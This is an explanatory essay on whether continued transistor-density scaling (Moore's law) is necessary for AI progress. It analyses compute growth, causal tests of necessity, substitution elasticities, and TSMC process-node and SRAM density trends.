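# Moore's law and AI progress: whether it is necessary, and what removing it would change

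## What Moore's law is and how computing power drives AI

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a modern chip has billions of them. The law is named after Gordon Moore, the engineer who first plotted the trend and later co-founded Intel. It describes one industry's track record and is not a law of physics. For decades, this doubling let each generation of computers do more for the same money.

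Artificial intelligence (AI) has relied on that growth. The systems behind today's chatbots are produced by enormous calculations, and they have improved as the calculations have grown. AI might need denser chips to keep improving, or it might manage without them through higher spending and better chip designs, algorithms and data. Which is true depends partly on how broadly one defines Moore's law, and also on the several steps that lead from a smaller transistor to a better model.

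### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Moore's original forecast was about the cost of each component on a chip. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) starts from a trade-off that every chip maker faced. Adding components, such as transistors, spreads the price of the silicon and its package more thinly, so the cost per component falls. But each extra component also makes a defect more likely, and past some point so many chips are faulty that the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that this cost was lowest at 50 components per chip in 1965, and he expected the lowest-cost number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when a component would cost a tenth as much to make. That number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason why it should not keep doing so for at least ten more years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. According to *1965*, the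 Computer History Museum's short history of the forecast, he based it on only five data points.

The yearly doubling held. Ten years later, in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth down by cause. The number of components on a chip had doubled sixteen times since the single transistor of 1959, an increase of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, and finer lines on the silicon for about 32. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in devices and circuits: designers had learned to waste less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps that isolate components from each other. He thought this source was nearly exhausted, with perhaps another factor of four left. Without it, he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

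People now quote this two-year doubling, but they often misdate it. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, and an essay on AI hardware in the magazine *Asterisk* both credit it to the 1965 article.

### Four quantities under one name

Writers use "Moore's law" for at least four different quantities, which rose together for so long that few people had to tell them apart. Here it refers to transistor density, the number of transistors per unit of chip area.

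The number of transistors on a chip is their density multiplied by the chip's area, so a manufacturer can raise it by making bigger chips. The three factors Moore gave in 1975 multiply to 64,000-fold growth, with density contributing a factor of 3,200 (32 × 100) and area a factor of 20.

Higher density lowers the cost per transistor only if the price of a square millimetre of finished silicon does not rise just as fast. According to estimates from the firm International Business Strategies, reproduced in Asterisk, cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 with the "28 nm" process node and rose afterwards. (A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, and its name no longer refers to a measurable length on the chip.) Density kept growing after 2011, though more slowly in recent years. Moore's law may therefore have ended more than a decade ago if it is judged by minimum cost per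 component, Moore's criterion in 1965, but not if it is judged by density. The estimates come from a single firm, so the exact year may not be reliable.

AI developers care about price-performance, the number of operations per second they get per dollar of hardware. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, measured it for 470 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, released between 2006 and 2021. Price-performance grew about 1.33-fold a year, doubling every 2.46 years, which is somewhat slower than the two-year doubling of Moore's law. For the 26 models that AI researchers commonly used, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but Epoch AI suspects that this partly reflects laboratories moving to better GPUs over time rather than faster progress in the hardware. Price-performance can rise without an increase in transistor density if chip design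 improves or the seller takes a lower profit margin, and it can stall despite rising density if the denser silicon costs enough.

### Dennard scaling and its end

Shrinking transistors once also made circuits faster without increasing the heat from each square millimetre of chip, a benefit at least as important to computer users as the first. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out what happens if an engineer shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ, lowers the voltages by the same factor, and raises the concentration of impurities in the silicon to match. The current and the switching time both fall by a factor of κ. Power is voltage times current, so the power of each circuit falls by κ². Its area also falls by κ², so each square millimetre gives off the same heat even though it holds more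 circuits. Dennard and colleagues tested these rules by building transistors at two scales a factor of five apart, and the measured behaviour matched closely when plotted on rescaled axes.

A typical generation had a κ of about 1.4, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). That gives twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times faster, which together can do nearly three times as much work per second for the same power.

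The scheme broke down because it depends on lowering the voltage, and leakage limited how far engineers could do that. A transistor that is off still leaks a little current, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier that should stop them. The spread of those energies depends on temperature, not transistor size, and corresponds to about 26 millivolts at room temperature. Dennard and colleagues had already noted that this part of a transistor's behaviour would not scale, but it made no practical difference while transistors switched on at around 800 millivolts. Leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that engineers take off that threshold, and by the 90-nanometre generation it was using a noticeable share of the whole chip's power budget. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, date the change slightly earlier, saying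 that supply voltage fell slowly if at all from the 130-nanometre generation onward.

With the voltage stuck, the energy of each switching event falls only by κ instead of κ³. For one generation the arithmetic looks like this:

| After one shrink (κ = 1.4) | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Switching speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per switching event | ÷ 2.7 | ÷ 1.4 |
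| Power per unit area at full speed | unchanged | × 2 |
| Work per second for the same power | × 2.7 | × 1.4 |

Doubling transistor density used to improve performance at constant power by three factors of 1.4, but since the mid-2000s it has brought roughly one. Asterisk notes that clock speeds have been flat since 2004. Chip designers turned instead to many slower units working side by side, which helps only with work that splits into independent pieces. AI work splits this way because most of it is multiplying large grids of numbers. Designers can therefore still turn extra transistors into extra AI performance, though each doubling brings a smaller gain than it used to.

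### What AI does with computing power

Current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training means showing the network examples and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Asterisk breaks it into the length of the training run, the number of processors, the peak speed of each, and the fraction of the time they spend calculating. That fraction is 30% to 75% at best, because processors sit idle while they wait for data from memory or from one another. Runs already last months, and few developers would want to wait years, so the main ways to increase training compute are to use more processors and faster ones.

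More training compute pays for a larger network and more examples, and the resulting improvement is surprisingly regular. Researchers measure a model's error by its loss, roughly how far its predictions are from the truth. In the version of the relationship that OpenAI published in 2020, as Asterisk reports it, ten times the compute gives a loss about 11% lower. This is a power law:

loss ∝ (training compute)^−0.05

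The exponent follows from the 11% figure, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3.5%, and a hundredfold increase lowers it by about 21%. Each further cut of the same proportion requires multiplying the compute by the same factor again, so steady improvement by this route needs exponential growth in computing power, which is why growth rates matter so much here. The power law doesn't show how much more useful a model becomes when its loss falls by 11%, and that is much harder to determine. Korinek, writing in 2024, adds that such relationships, known as scaling laws, had held for more than a decade.

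Developers use computing power to train the final model and to run many experiments to find out which methods work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a calculation, following Ho and Whitfill, in which computing power and researchers' labour are both research inputs, and computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending. If that is roughly right, scarcer computing power would slow the search for better algorithms as well as the training runs.

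Running a finished model, called inference, also takes computing power for every answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that extra compute at this stage can improve the answer, and OpenAI's o1 was an early model built to take advantage of this. To some extent, developers can use more compute in either training or inference to need less in the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that ten to a hundred times more training compute can reduce inference compute by about a factor of ten.

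### The accounting identity

A simple piece of bookkeeping connects all this to money and to algorithms:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Training compute is spending multiplied by operations per dollar. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a newer method needs for the same performance. If a new method reaches last year's result with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is the amount a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the old methods.

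When quantities multiply, so do their growth factors. Korinek supplies round numbers for an example. Training compute had been doubling every six months, which is 16-fold over two years. He assigns a factor of 2 to Moore's law and the other 8 to spending, and adds a gain of 2.5-fold a year from algorithms. Per year, that comes to

1.41 (hardware) × 2.83 (spending) × 2.5 (algorithms) = 10

The growth factors for hardware, spending and algorithms multiply to give the tenfold total, so their logarithms add up to the logarithm of ten. Each factor's share of log growth is its logarithm divided by that sum. In base 10 the sum is 1, so the logarithms are the shares: 0.15 for hardware, 0.45 for spending and 0.40 for algorithms.

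The hardware share changes moderately with the inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows 2-fold to 6-fold a year, which would put the hardware share between 17% (at 2-fold) and 11% (at 6-fold). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hardware price-performance grows about 1.3-fold a year, a little below Korinek's 1.41. That would also put the share at about 11% if total growth stayed at tenfold.

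A share of log growth can differ greatly from an ordinary percentage. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency to a series of innovations. Two of them make up about 1,309-fold: the move from an older network design to the transformer (the design behind current language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. That is 39% of 3,360 but 88% of the log growth. The log share is the sensible figure, since everything else together multiplied efficiency by only 2.6.

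The same result suggests that the three terms in the identity may not be independent. Those two innovations save more compute the larger the training run, so part of what looks like better algorithms may come from using bigger computers. A slowdown in hardware or in spending could therefore reduce the algorithmic term too.

Moore's law enters in the middle term, and it is only a part of it. Operations per dollar is itself a product:

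operations per dollar = transistors per mm² × mm² of silicon per dollar × operations per second per transistor × seconds of use

Density is the first of these factors. The price of silicon, including the seller's margin, determines the second. Chip design strongly affects the third, and the fourth depends on how long the chips last and how busy the developer keeps them. Design alone can make a large difference. The National Research Council compared chips from similar manufacturing generations and found that those built for a single application were roughly a thousand times more energy-efficient than general-purpose processors. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, which examines where computer performance will come from after miniaturisation, predicts substantial but uneven and sporadic gains from software, algorithms and hardware design.

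Korinek's 15% therefore covers the whole middle term, although he labels it Moore's law. Density alone could have contributed less, if better design produced some of the gain, or more, if rising silicon prices offset part of the gain from density.

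## Necessary, contributing and redundant drivers

If better hardware supplied 15% of the growth in effective compute, as Korinek's round numbers imply, it may or may not have been necessary. Without it, developers might have reached a given goal late, or more spending and better algorithms might have made up the difference.

A driver is any source of growth in effective compute, such as denser chips, larger budgets or better algorithms. It is necessary if developers reach a given result by a given date with it but would miss that date without it. It is contributing if they would still meet the date without it, but reach the result later than they do with it. It is redundant if other drivers would fully make up for its loss, so that developers would reach the result just as soon.

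### The but-for test

The definition of a necessary driver resembles a legal test. To decide whether a defendant caused a harm, courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without what the defendant did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this "but for" test as by far the dominant explicit test in both criminal law and torts (civil wrongs). It is appealing because it identifies what made a difference to the outcome.

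The but-for test counts too many things as causes. When a ship sinks in a storm, its cargo would not have been lost but for the storm, but the same is true of the decision to build the ship and the buyer's decision to order the goods. This example comes from the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *FCA v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021). The claim that today's AI would not exist but for the transistor is true but unhelpful for the same reason.

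The test also leaves out real causes. Suppose two fires join and burn down a house, and each was big enough to destroy it alone. Removing only one would not have saved the house, so the test counts neither as a cause. Lawyers call such an outcome overdetermined.

No single cause was enough in the UK Supreme Court case either. The British government closed businesses across the country in March 2020 because of Covid-19, and some of those businesses had insurance against interruption from a case of disease within 25 miles. The insurers argued that the government would have acted the same way if any one of those 25-mile circles had been free of Covid-19. The court agreed that it probably would have. But about 20 such circles cover England, and the argument applies equally to each, so it implies that no case anywhere caused the closures. The court rejected the argument and treated all the cases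 as equal causes, comparing them to 20 people who push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough.

Drivers of AI progress can combine like this too. If chips, budgets and algorithms each doubled effective compute every year, any two of them would deliver a 1,024-fold gain in five years, while one alone would deliver only 32-fold. Developers aiming for a thousandfold gain could therefore lose any one driver, so none of the three is necessary, but they would need the other two to continue. Tests that removed only one driver at a time would miss this dependence.

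### Causes that something else could have replaced

We can call something a cause without claiming that the result depended on it. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie gives the example of a house fire that investigators trace to a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also required flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place to stop it. But it belonged to a set of conditions that together were enough to start the fire, and the others would not have been enough without it. Mackie calls this an inus condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

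In symbols, the result occurs exactly when this holds:

(A and X) or Y

A is the short circuit, X is the other conditions that together with A are enough to start the fire, and Y covers every other set of conditions that would be enough. Saying that the short circuit caused the fire usually means that A and X were present and Y was absent.

There are two conceivable routes to a thousandfold gain in effective compute within ten years. In the first, chips get denser while budgets grow and algorithms improve at a moderate pace. In the second, budgets grow and algorithms improve fast enough to produce the whole gain without denser chips. The claim that Moore's law drove AI progress is true if history followed the first route. The claim that AI progress needs Moore's law is much stronger, because it is true only if no route of the second kind was available. A chart on which chips and AI models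 improve together supports the first claim but is almost no evidence for the second.

Some inus conditions are also necessary for the effect itself. Mackie's example is the yellow fever virus, which does not make everyone ill, because some people are immune, but is part of every set of conditions that produces the disease. Current AI likewise needs computer chips of some kind. Denser chips may be more like the short circuit, which is a needed part of one set of conditions that causes a fire but is absent from others.

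What counts as the cause also depends on the comparison. The virus explains what causes influenza in people generally, but not why only some of the people exposed to it fall ill. Mackie calls the range of cases assumed in a question its causal field. Transistor density changed enormously between 1976 and 2026, so it can explain part of the difference between computers from those two years. But two AI laboratories that buy the same chips in the same month have the same density, so comparing them can only show the effects of other factors, such as money, algorithms or data, however much density mattered to both.

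The closest analogy to a redundant driver is a crime story that Mackie takes from earlier writers. Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they had refused, the head of their gang would have sent other members because of that refusal. Denser chips are similarly redundant only if firms respond to a stall in density by spending more, designing better chips or finding better algorithms than they otherwise would have, and by enough to make up for the lost density gains. If the other drivers only continue as before, growth slows by the amount density used to add. Calling Moore's law redundant is therefore a claim about how firms would respond to its failure, and the fact that spending and algorithms already contribute more than chips is not evidence for it.

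### Level and growth

Effective compute is a product, so it is zero if any of its factors is zero. AI therefore requires both chips and money. This kind of necessity concerns the level of each factor, and because it applies to every factor, it cannot distinguish between them.

If one factor stops growing, it keeps its current value while the others continue to grow. Suppose transistor density grows 1.25-fold a year and everything else combined grows 2-fold, so the total grows 2.5-fold a year. If density stops growing, the total still grows 2-fold a year.

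Past growth in density was almost certainly necessary for present-day AI. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, according to the economist Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*. Matching the transistor count of a single modern machine with machines of that period would take 100 million of them, and an AI developer uses many thousands of chips far larger than a desktop's. No budget could have filled that gap. (Bigger chips account for some of the increase, so density's part is smaller than 100 million, though still huge.)

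Even if the growth of the past fifty years was necessary for AI progress, the next doubling may not be. The other drivers would have had to supply an extra factor of many millions to replace that growth, but they need to supply only an extra factor of two to replace one further doubling.

### Targets and deadlines

Courts have tried to repair the but-for test by describing the outcome more precisely, asking whether a house would have burned down where, when and in the manner that it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a sufficiently fine description seems to make everything the cause of everything else. A particular AI model, finished on a particular day on particular chips, needed those chips. If the outcome is as vague as "advanced AI at some point", hardly anything is necessary. The choice of description can produce either answer, so a writer has to specify the target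 and deadline before asking whether Moore's law is necessary.

Some invented numbers make the dependence visible. Let density grow 1.25-fold a year and the other drivers together 2-fold, and set the target at a thousandfold gain in effective compute. The time it takes is

years = ln(1,000) / ln(growth per year)

With density improving, growth is 2.5-fold a year and the target takes 6.91 / 0.916 = 7.5 years. Without it, growth is 2-fold and the target takes 6.91 / 0.693, just under 10 years.

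| Deadline | Gain with denser chips | Gain without | Density, for a thousandfold target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 610-fold | 128-fold | too little even with it |
| 8 years | 1,526-fold | 256-fold | necessary |
| 10 years | 9,537-fold | 1,024-fold | contributing |

Density is necessary for every deadline between 7.5 years and just under 10. The last row shows that a contributing driver can still have a large effect. Developers reach the thousandfold target on time without denser chips, but with them they would have more than nine times as much effective compute by the same date.

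Necessity is also a matter of degree. Meeting the 8-year deadline requires total growth of at least 2.37-fold a year, so density has to supply 1.19-fold. Density growth could slow from 1.25-fold to 1.19-fold a year without causing a missed deadline, but it could not stop. With a 10-year deadline, density growth is just barely unnecessary, because the remaining drivers have to supply 1.995-fold a year and they supply 2-fold. If algorithms improved slightly more slowly than expected, density growth would be necessary again.

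The length of the delay follows from density's share of log growth, which is 0.223 / 0.916, or 24%:

time without a driver = time with it / (1 − its share of log growth)

Dividing 7.5 years by 0.76 gives about 10 years again, so the target takes 32% longer without denser chips. The same percentage applies to any other target, so larger gains are delayed by more years. A millionfold gain takes about 15 years with denser chips and 20 without. Density is therefore necessary for deadlines within a range of about five years, up from two and a half for the original target.

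Density and the other drivers are both necessary to meet the 8-year deadline, but this does not make density the main driver. Density accounts for 24% of log growth and the other drivers for 76%. Density alone, at 1.25-fold a year, would take 31 years to produce a thousandfold gain.

### How easily one input replaces another

Because this arithmetic multiplies the gains, it assumes that a factor of two from algorithms is as good as a factor of two from chips, which may be false. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced independently in 1932 and 1933, according to the HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. Roughly, it is the percentage by which firms change the proportions of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If chips become 1% more expensive relative to labour and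 firms respond by using 2% more labour per chip, the elasticity is 2.

The usual formula is the CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, traces it to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. With two inputs F and G that carry equal weight, and an elasticity of σ, output is

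output = [½ F^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ G^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is exactly 1 the formula breaks down, and its limit is √F × √G. Let F stay fixed at 1, as frozen hardware would, while G rises from 1 to 100:

| Elasticity | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 / (½ + ½ × 1/100) | 1.98 |
| 1 | √1 × √100 | 10 |
| 2 | (½ + ½ × √100)² | 30.25 |

The same hundredfold increase nearly doubles output at an elasticity of 0.5 and multiplies it by 30 at a higher one. At 0.5, output can approach 2 but never reach it, so replacement looks easy at first and then nearly stops. Tripling G raises output to 1.5, while a 19-fold increase raises it only to 1.9.

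If the elasticity σ is 1 or more, growth in G can eventually make up for a fixed F, so whether F must grow depends on how long people are prepared to wait. If σ is below 1, growth in G can never reach a target above that ceiling unless F also improves. If hardware and algorithms were related this way, with σ at 0.5, a freeze in hardware would permanently rule out a threefold gain. Such a limit wouldn't show up in the accounting identity for effective compute, because a simple product behaves like the case where σ is 1.

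Economists often call an input that holds back the rest a weak link. Jones gives the example that people have 100 million times the transistors they once had but are far less than 100 million times as productive. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and economic growth to economists' view that weak links are serious constraints.

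Perfect substitution implies, oddly, that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points this out and instead treats research tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61.

The elasticity is hard to measure. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it for computing power and labour in AI research, and gets 2.58 with one specification and about zero with another. Small changes reveal very little about it. If G rises by 10% in the example above, output rises by 4.8% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 4.9% at an elasticity of 2, a gap that ordinary noise would easily hide. The formula also assumes that the elasticity stays constant. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, which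 concerns AI's effect on economic growth, argues that the overall elasticity observed at present is not enough to establish whether a bottleneck exists. An industry that has easily swapped money for chips so far could still hit a bottleneck.

### Backups that fail together

A backup is useful only if it still works when the thing it backs up has failed. Mackie's cricket example shows how a common cause can be overlooked. A team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, is injured during a match. He cannot bat in the second innings, and his substitute drops a catch that he would have taken. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, so by the but-for test neither mattered. Without the injury, however, neither would have happened and the team would have won.

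Testing the drivers of AI one at a time carries the same risk, because losing one can weaken the others. Larger budgets can make up for a lack of denser chips only while investors keep paying, and some investors may be paying because they expect computing to get cheaper. A stall in density could then reduce spending just when developers needed more of it. It could also shrink the measured gains from algorithms, because the largest of them grow with the size of the training run. A war that closed the most advanced chip factories would do more damage, because it would stop the denser chips and also cut the supply of existing designs that larger budgets would have bought.

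In the earlier example, with its target of a thousandfold gain and a deadline of 10 years, the reaction of the other drivers decides which kind of driver density is:

| Growth of the other drivers after density stops | Time to the target | Density is |
|---|---|---|
| rises to 2.5-fold a year | 7.5 years | redundant |
| stays at 2-fold a year | just under 10 years | contributing |
| falls to 1.8-fold a year | 11.8 years | necessary |

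Density grew 1.25-fold a year in all three cases before growth stopped, so we can't use that rate to distinguish between them, however precisely we measure it.

### The density freeze and the hardware freeze

A but-for question also has to specify what replaces the thing removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a sailor who drowns after a defendant has destroyed the life preserver on a tug. Without the defendant's act, the tug might have had a working life preserver, or heavy seas might have destroyed it anyway. The sailor's chances depend on which of these one assumes, and the phrase "but for" doesn't specify which.

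"Without Moore's law" is unclear in the same way, and it has two main meanings. In a density freeze, the number of transistors per square millimetre stops improving but everything else continues. Designers still get more operations out of each transistor, the price of silicon changes as it would have anyway, and spending grows and algorithms improve as before. In a hardware freeze, price-performance itself stops improving, for whatever reason, so a dollar buys the same number of operations every year. Both freezes remove some of the growth in hardware, but existing chips remain and factories can keep making more of them.

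Freezing chip density and freezing all hardware improvement can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the invented 2-fold annual growth from the other drivers combines 1.25-fold from hardware improvements other than density with 1.6-fold from spending and algorithms. With density frozen, growth is still 2-fold a year, and reaching the thousandfold target still takes just under 10 years. With all hardware frozen, growth falls to 1.6-fold a year, and reaching the target takes 14.7 years. If the deadline is 12 years, denser chips are a contributing driver, while better hardware as a whole is a necessary one.

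Someone who warns that AI will stall when Moore's law ends may be picturing a hardware freeze, in which computing stops getting cheaper, while someone who replies that chip designers have plenty of ideas left is picturing a density freeze. Because they have different scenarios in mind, both could be right about a 12-year deadline, and they could argue for a long time without actually disagreeing.

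The freezes are harder to separate in practice. Some design improvements rely on extra transistors, for instance to add a unit that does one common calculation quickly. Designers would have less room for that once density stopped rising, so a real density freeze would probably slow design as well, and its effects would fall somewhere between the two idealized cases.

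## How far transistor scaling has slowed

Transistor density now grows much more slowly than it used to, so a freeze would remove only the growth that is left. Moore's law implies 41% more transistors per square millimetre each year. Between 2020 and 2025, the leading manufacturer achieved about 8% a year for a typical mix of circuits. Logic circuits are still shrinking at a moderate pace, but the memory beside them has almost stopped shrinking.

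### Density by process node

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia, Apple and many others, publishes how much each new process node improves on an earlier one. TSMC claims that its 7 nm process fits three times as much logic (the circuits that calculate) into the same area as its 16 nm process. The two entered volume production about three years apart, so logic density was still doubling in just under two years around 2018. The steps since 5 nm have been smaller:

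| Step | Logic density | Chip density | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm to 3 nm (N3E) | × 1.6 | × 1.3 | + 18–20% | − 34% |
| 3 nm (N3E) to 2 nm (N2) | up to × 1.2 | × 1.15 | + 10–15% | − 25–30% |
| 2 nm (N2P) to A16 | — | up to × 1.1 | + 8–10% | − 15–20% |
| 2 nm (N2) to A14 | over × 1.2 | — | up to + 15% | up to − 30% |

N3E and N2P are improved versions of the 3 nm and 2 nm processes. The figures for 3 nm come from TSMC and from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node*. Tom's Hardware reported that the 2 nm process entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025. TSMC plans to have A16 ready for production in 2026 and A14 in 2028. A designer can take the full gain in either speed or power, but not in both.

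Chip density is lower than logic density because chips also contain memory and analog circuits. AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* reports that TSMC assumes a mix of 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analog circuits. Suppose those are shares of the area, the logic becomes 1.6 times denser, and the rest does not shrink. The chip then needs 0.5/1.6 + 0.5 = 0.81 of its former area, so it is only 1.23 times denser. Even if the logic shrank to nothing, the other half would remain, so density would only double.

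From 5 nm, which entered production in 2020, to 2 nm, density rises about 1.9-fold for logic and 1.5-fold for the mixed chip (the product of the first two rows). Power improved more, with a 2 nm circuit using less than half the power of a 5 nm one at the same speed.

Some of that saving comes from a new transistor shape. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* explains that in the 2 nm generation the gate, which switches the transistor on and off, surrounds the channel on all sides, so it controls the current better. New processes could therefore keep improving transistors even if density stopped increasing.

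These figures come from the company selling the chips, and not all of them agree. In *IEDM 2025*, the chip analyst Scotten Jones (2025) measured the bars of a power-efficiency graph that TSMC showed at a conference. From 7 nm onward, the bars rose faster than TSMC's announcements implied, and TSMC left the graph out of the final paper. TSMC appears to be ahead on density, however. All About Industries cites the analysis firm TechInsights, which estimates about 313 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's 2 nm logic, against 238 million for Intel's competing process and 231 million for Samsung's.

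### On-chip memory

Processors keep the data they are working on in static random-access memory (SRAM), which sits on the same piece of silicon as the logic. SRAM consists of many millions of copies of a small circuit, called a cell, that stores one bit. Designers can save space in logic by rearranging circuits and wiring, but they have already packed the SRAM cell very tightly.

The memory cell measured 0.027 square micrometres at 7 nm, according to Jones. It measured 0.021 at 5 nm, and WikiChip's *IEDM 2022* (2022) found exactly the same size in N3E, the 3 nm version that most customers were expected to use. TSMC's *Memory*, a summary of the company's research, gives 0.021 for the 2 nm process too. IEEE Spectrum (2025) reported that the densest memory blocks of both TSMC and Intel used a cell of that size and stored 38.1 megabits per square millimetre.

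That is still more than the 32 megabits that TSMC's Geoffrey Yeap gave for the 5 nm generation, as Lammers reported. The improvement came from reducing the share of the area taken up by supporting circuits. At 5 nm, 32 million cells of 0.021 square micrometres filled 67% of each square millimetre. At 2 nm, the cells fill 80%. If the cell size stays the same, eliminating the supporting circuits altogether would increase density by only another 25%.

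WikiChip calculated the effect on a hypothetical chip with ten billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. The chip would measure 255 mm² at 16 nm, 56 mm² at 5 nm and 44 mm² at 3 nm, while SRAM's share of the area would rise from about 18% to 22.5% and then to nearly 30%. The more memory a design has, the less it gains from each new process. WikiChip expected some AI hardware start-ups to run into trouble early because SRAM covers much of their chips.

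The figures for logic, mixed chips and SRAM can be set against Moore's law over the five and a half years from the start of 5 nm production to the start of 2 nm production:

| | Total gain | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | × 6.7 | 41% | 2 years |
| Logic | × 1.9 | 13% | 6 years |
| TSMC's mixed chip | × 1.5 | 8% | 9.5 years |
| SRAM | × 1.2 | 3% | 22 years |

Measured in log growth, density on the mixed chip grew at about a fifth of the Moore's law pace, with logic at a third and SRAM at less than a tenth. For a chip with this mix, the slowdown has therefore already removed roughly four fifths of the density growth that a complete freeze would remove.

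### Longer records and the optimism of 2021

A longer record also shows a slowdown. In *What's next for computing?*, Jonathan Koomey (2026) plots the number of transistors on central processing units (CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers) from 1975 to 2025 against a line that doubles every two years, and concludes that Moore's law is definitely slowing. The data come from a database that Koomey Analytics and colleagues at MIT built and planned to release in November 2026. Koomey gives no growth rates with the chart, so it is better evidence that a slowdown has occurred than of its size.

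The trend in charts like this one depends on how they summarize each year's chips. Koomey uses the geometric mean, so a single giant chip has little influence. Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023) plots the highest count of each year, up to 2021. One very large chip can raise the highest count, and several small, cheap ones can lower the mean, without any change in density. Neither chart describes AI hardware. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of 16-bit calculations on these chips doubled every 1.43 years, much faster than density.

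In 2021 there was still a good case that growth in transistor density had not slowed at all. Density on leading chips had risen more than 30-million-fold in 50 years, close to a steady exponential. Experts had wrongly predicted the end of the trend many times, and industry roadmaps still included years of further shrinking. Optimists argued that people should assume the trend would continue, and that if it did fail, AI developers could afford to buy far more silicon.

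The second half of that argument has held up well, since spending on AI hardware and AI chip performance have both grown enormously. The density forecast has not held up. Even a doubling every two and a half years would have quadrupled density between 2020 and 2025, but the densest chips on sale at the end of that period were only about 35% denser. Timing explains some of the shortfall, because no 2 nm chips had yet reached the market and density has often dipped below its trend just before a major new process. But another 15% or 20% would not close the gap.

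The optimists' main oversight was SRAM. They had worried more about DRAM, the separate chips that serve as a computer's main memory, but DRAM has done slightly better than they feared, doubling about once a decade. They also hoped that one of many new memory technologies would replace the old ones, but little has been heard of most of them since. Past false alarms about scaling were a good reason to doubt the next one, but they were weak evidence about SRAM, which had its own limits.

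### Roadmaps for the 2030s

The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), an industry forecast, has pushed back one of its main milestones, a half-pitch of 8 nm, from 2028 to 2033. The half-pitch is half the distance from one wire to the next where the wires are most closely packed. The IRDS suggests that manufacturers have less need for finer wires because they have found other ways to save space, such as moving the wires that supply power to the back of the chip. That may be so, but manufacturers would also turn to such methods if finer wires had become too difficult to make.

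The Belgian research centre imec expects the next large gain to come from stacking transistors. Chips use two complementary types of transistor, which currently sit side by side, and a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) puts one on top of the other. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* says chip makers will most likely introduce CFETs from the A7 node onward, and the design could extend the roadmap to at least A3. According to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, imec expects A7 in 2033 and A3 by 2038.

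The dimensions on that roadmap imply a rate of growth. The area of a basic block of logic is roughly proportional to the spacing between transistor gates multiplied by the height of the block:

2 nm: 48 nm × 132 nm = 6,336 nm²
A3: 39 nm × 50 nm = 1,950 nm²

That makes logic 3.2 times denser after about 12 years, or roughly 10% denser each year, close to the 13% of the early 2020s. Moore's law would make it 64 times denser over the same period. The shorter blocks contribute a factor of 2.64. Gate spacing contributes only 1.23, because imec expects it to stay at 42 nm from A10 through A5.

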